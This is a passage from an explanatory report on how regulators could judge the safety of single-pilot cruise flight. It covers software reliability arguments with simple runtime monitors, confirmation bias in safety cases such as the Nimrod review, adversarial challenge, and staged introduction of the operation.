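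Decomposition works less well with two programs that back each other up. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independent teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby showed that engineers can multiply when a complex main system has a runtime monitor so simple that it may have no faults. A faultless monitor works on every input, however difficult, so the chance of an undetected failure is at most the main system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is faulty. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* emphasizes how easy this makes the calculation for a working engineer.

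Suppose the main system fails once in ten million hours and there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a fault. The chance of both in a given hour is then one in a billion. Testing would need to cover about 30 million hours instead of three billion. That is still ten years of flying for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and the calculation assumes that the monitor has its own sensors and a safe action to trigger.

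### Confirmation bias

A common criticism of safety cases is that their authors know the conclusion before they start. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recently completed safety case. A public review led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the work on that safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

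This bias also affects conventional certification, which accepted Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. A safety case at least gives critics specific written claims to challenge, but it can also seem more rigorous than it is, because a diagram can look tidy even when the evidence behind it is poor.

As a remedy, Alves and colleagues recommend "dialectical challenge", in which other people try to defeat the argument. For the cruise case, a regulator could pay a separate team, with full access to the data, to write the strongest argument that the operation is less safe than today's. The manufacturer would have to record every objection, including those it could not answer, and its answers to the rest. The manufacturer could also publish the pass marks for each trial before running it, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

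Reviewers also need to see the original data, because a summary can leave out the most awkward result, as happened with the unfit first officer in the A320 sleep experiment. None of these remedies is complete, because challengers often share the applicant's training and assumptions, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep their data secret.

### Introducing the operation in stages

A regulator can judge a fleet's safety in stages instead of for its whole lifetime at the start. Rushby points out that a new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so the first prediction needs to cover only the first six months or so. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six months with more aircraft. If something goes wrong, the authorities can ground the fleet until the problem is fixed, as they did with the Boeing 787. If the software has a 90% chance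 of being fault-free, the figures in the table above imply a risk of about 3% of a first failure during a stage that doubles the total flying time.

For cruise with one pilot, a sequence might look like this:

1. Both pilots work normally while the new equipment records what it would have done.
2. The equipment takes over its tasks. The second pilot stays at the controls but speaks or acts only when necessary, and the airline logs each occasion.
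3. The second pilot rests in the cockpit for short segments on a few routes close to suitable airports.
4. The airline extends the segments and routes, provided the results stay within limits fixed in advance.

The second pilot is on board throughout, so the airline can return to normal working within a day if the results are bad. But Rushby's argument for stages concerns software, and an early failure could still kill everyone on an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that regulators might set less strict requirements for a new system, but describe this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

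The early stages would quickly answer some of the questions in the cruise case. Airlines would learn how many segments ended early, and why. The log from the second stage would provide the missing figures on cross-checking. If the second pilot did not have to correct any dangerous errors in 300,000 hours, airlines could be 95% confident that such errors happen less than about once in 100,000 hours.

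Accidents are too rare to be useful in the same way. In *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, Prinzel, Krois and colleagues cite seven major accidents to scheduled US airlines between 2010 and 2021, or about one per 31 million flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 750,000 single-pilot hours a year would have one such accident about every 40 years. If flying with one pilot doubled the rate, the fleet would have one about every 20 years, and most of its aircraft might be retired before anyone could be confident that the rate was higher.

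Prinzel and colleagues argue that the absence of accidents is not enough to measure safety. They favour continuously monitoring flight data for warning signs, such as the near misses between airliners at American airports in 2023. For cruise, the signs could include late replies to controllers and unplanned changes of altitude. These events happen often enough to count, but connecting them with accidents requires a further argument.

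That argument is hardest to make while both pilots are still at the controls. When the second pilot corrects an error, nobody can tell whether the first would have noticed it soon after. A pilot may also be more alert with a colleague present, or more careless because someone else is checking. The log can therefore show which errors occur with two pilots, but the error rate with one pilot has to be measured in the later stages, when the protection is already weaker.

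Changes to the software also limit how far its operating record can serve as evidence of safety. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a correction may introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only direct way to gain confidence in the corrected software is another long period without failure. An airline that had flown 300,000 hours without failure on one version could count them towards the next only if engineers showed that the change did not affect the relevant functions.
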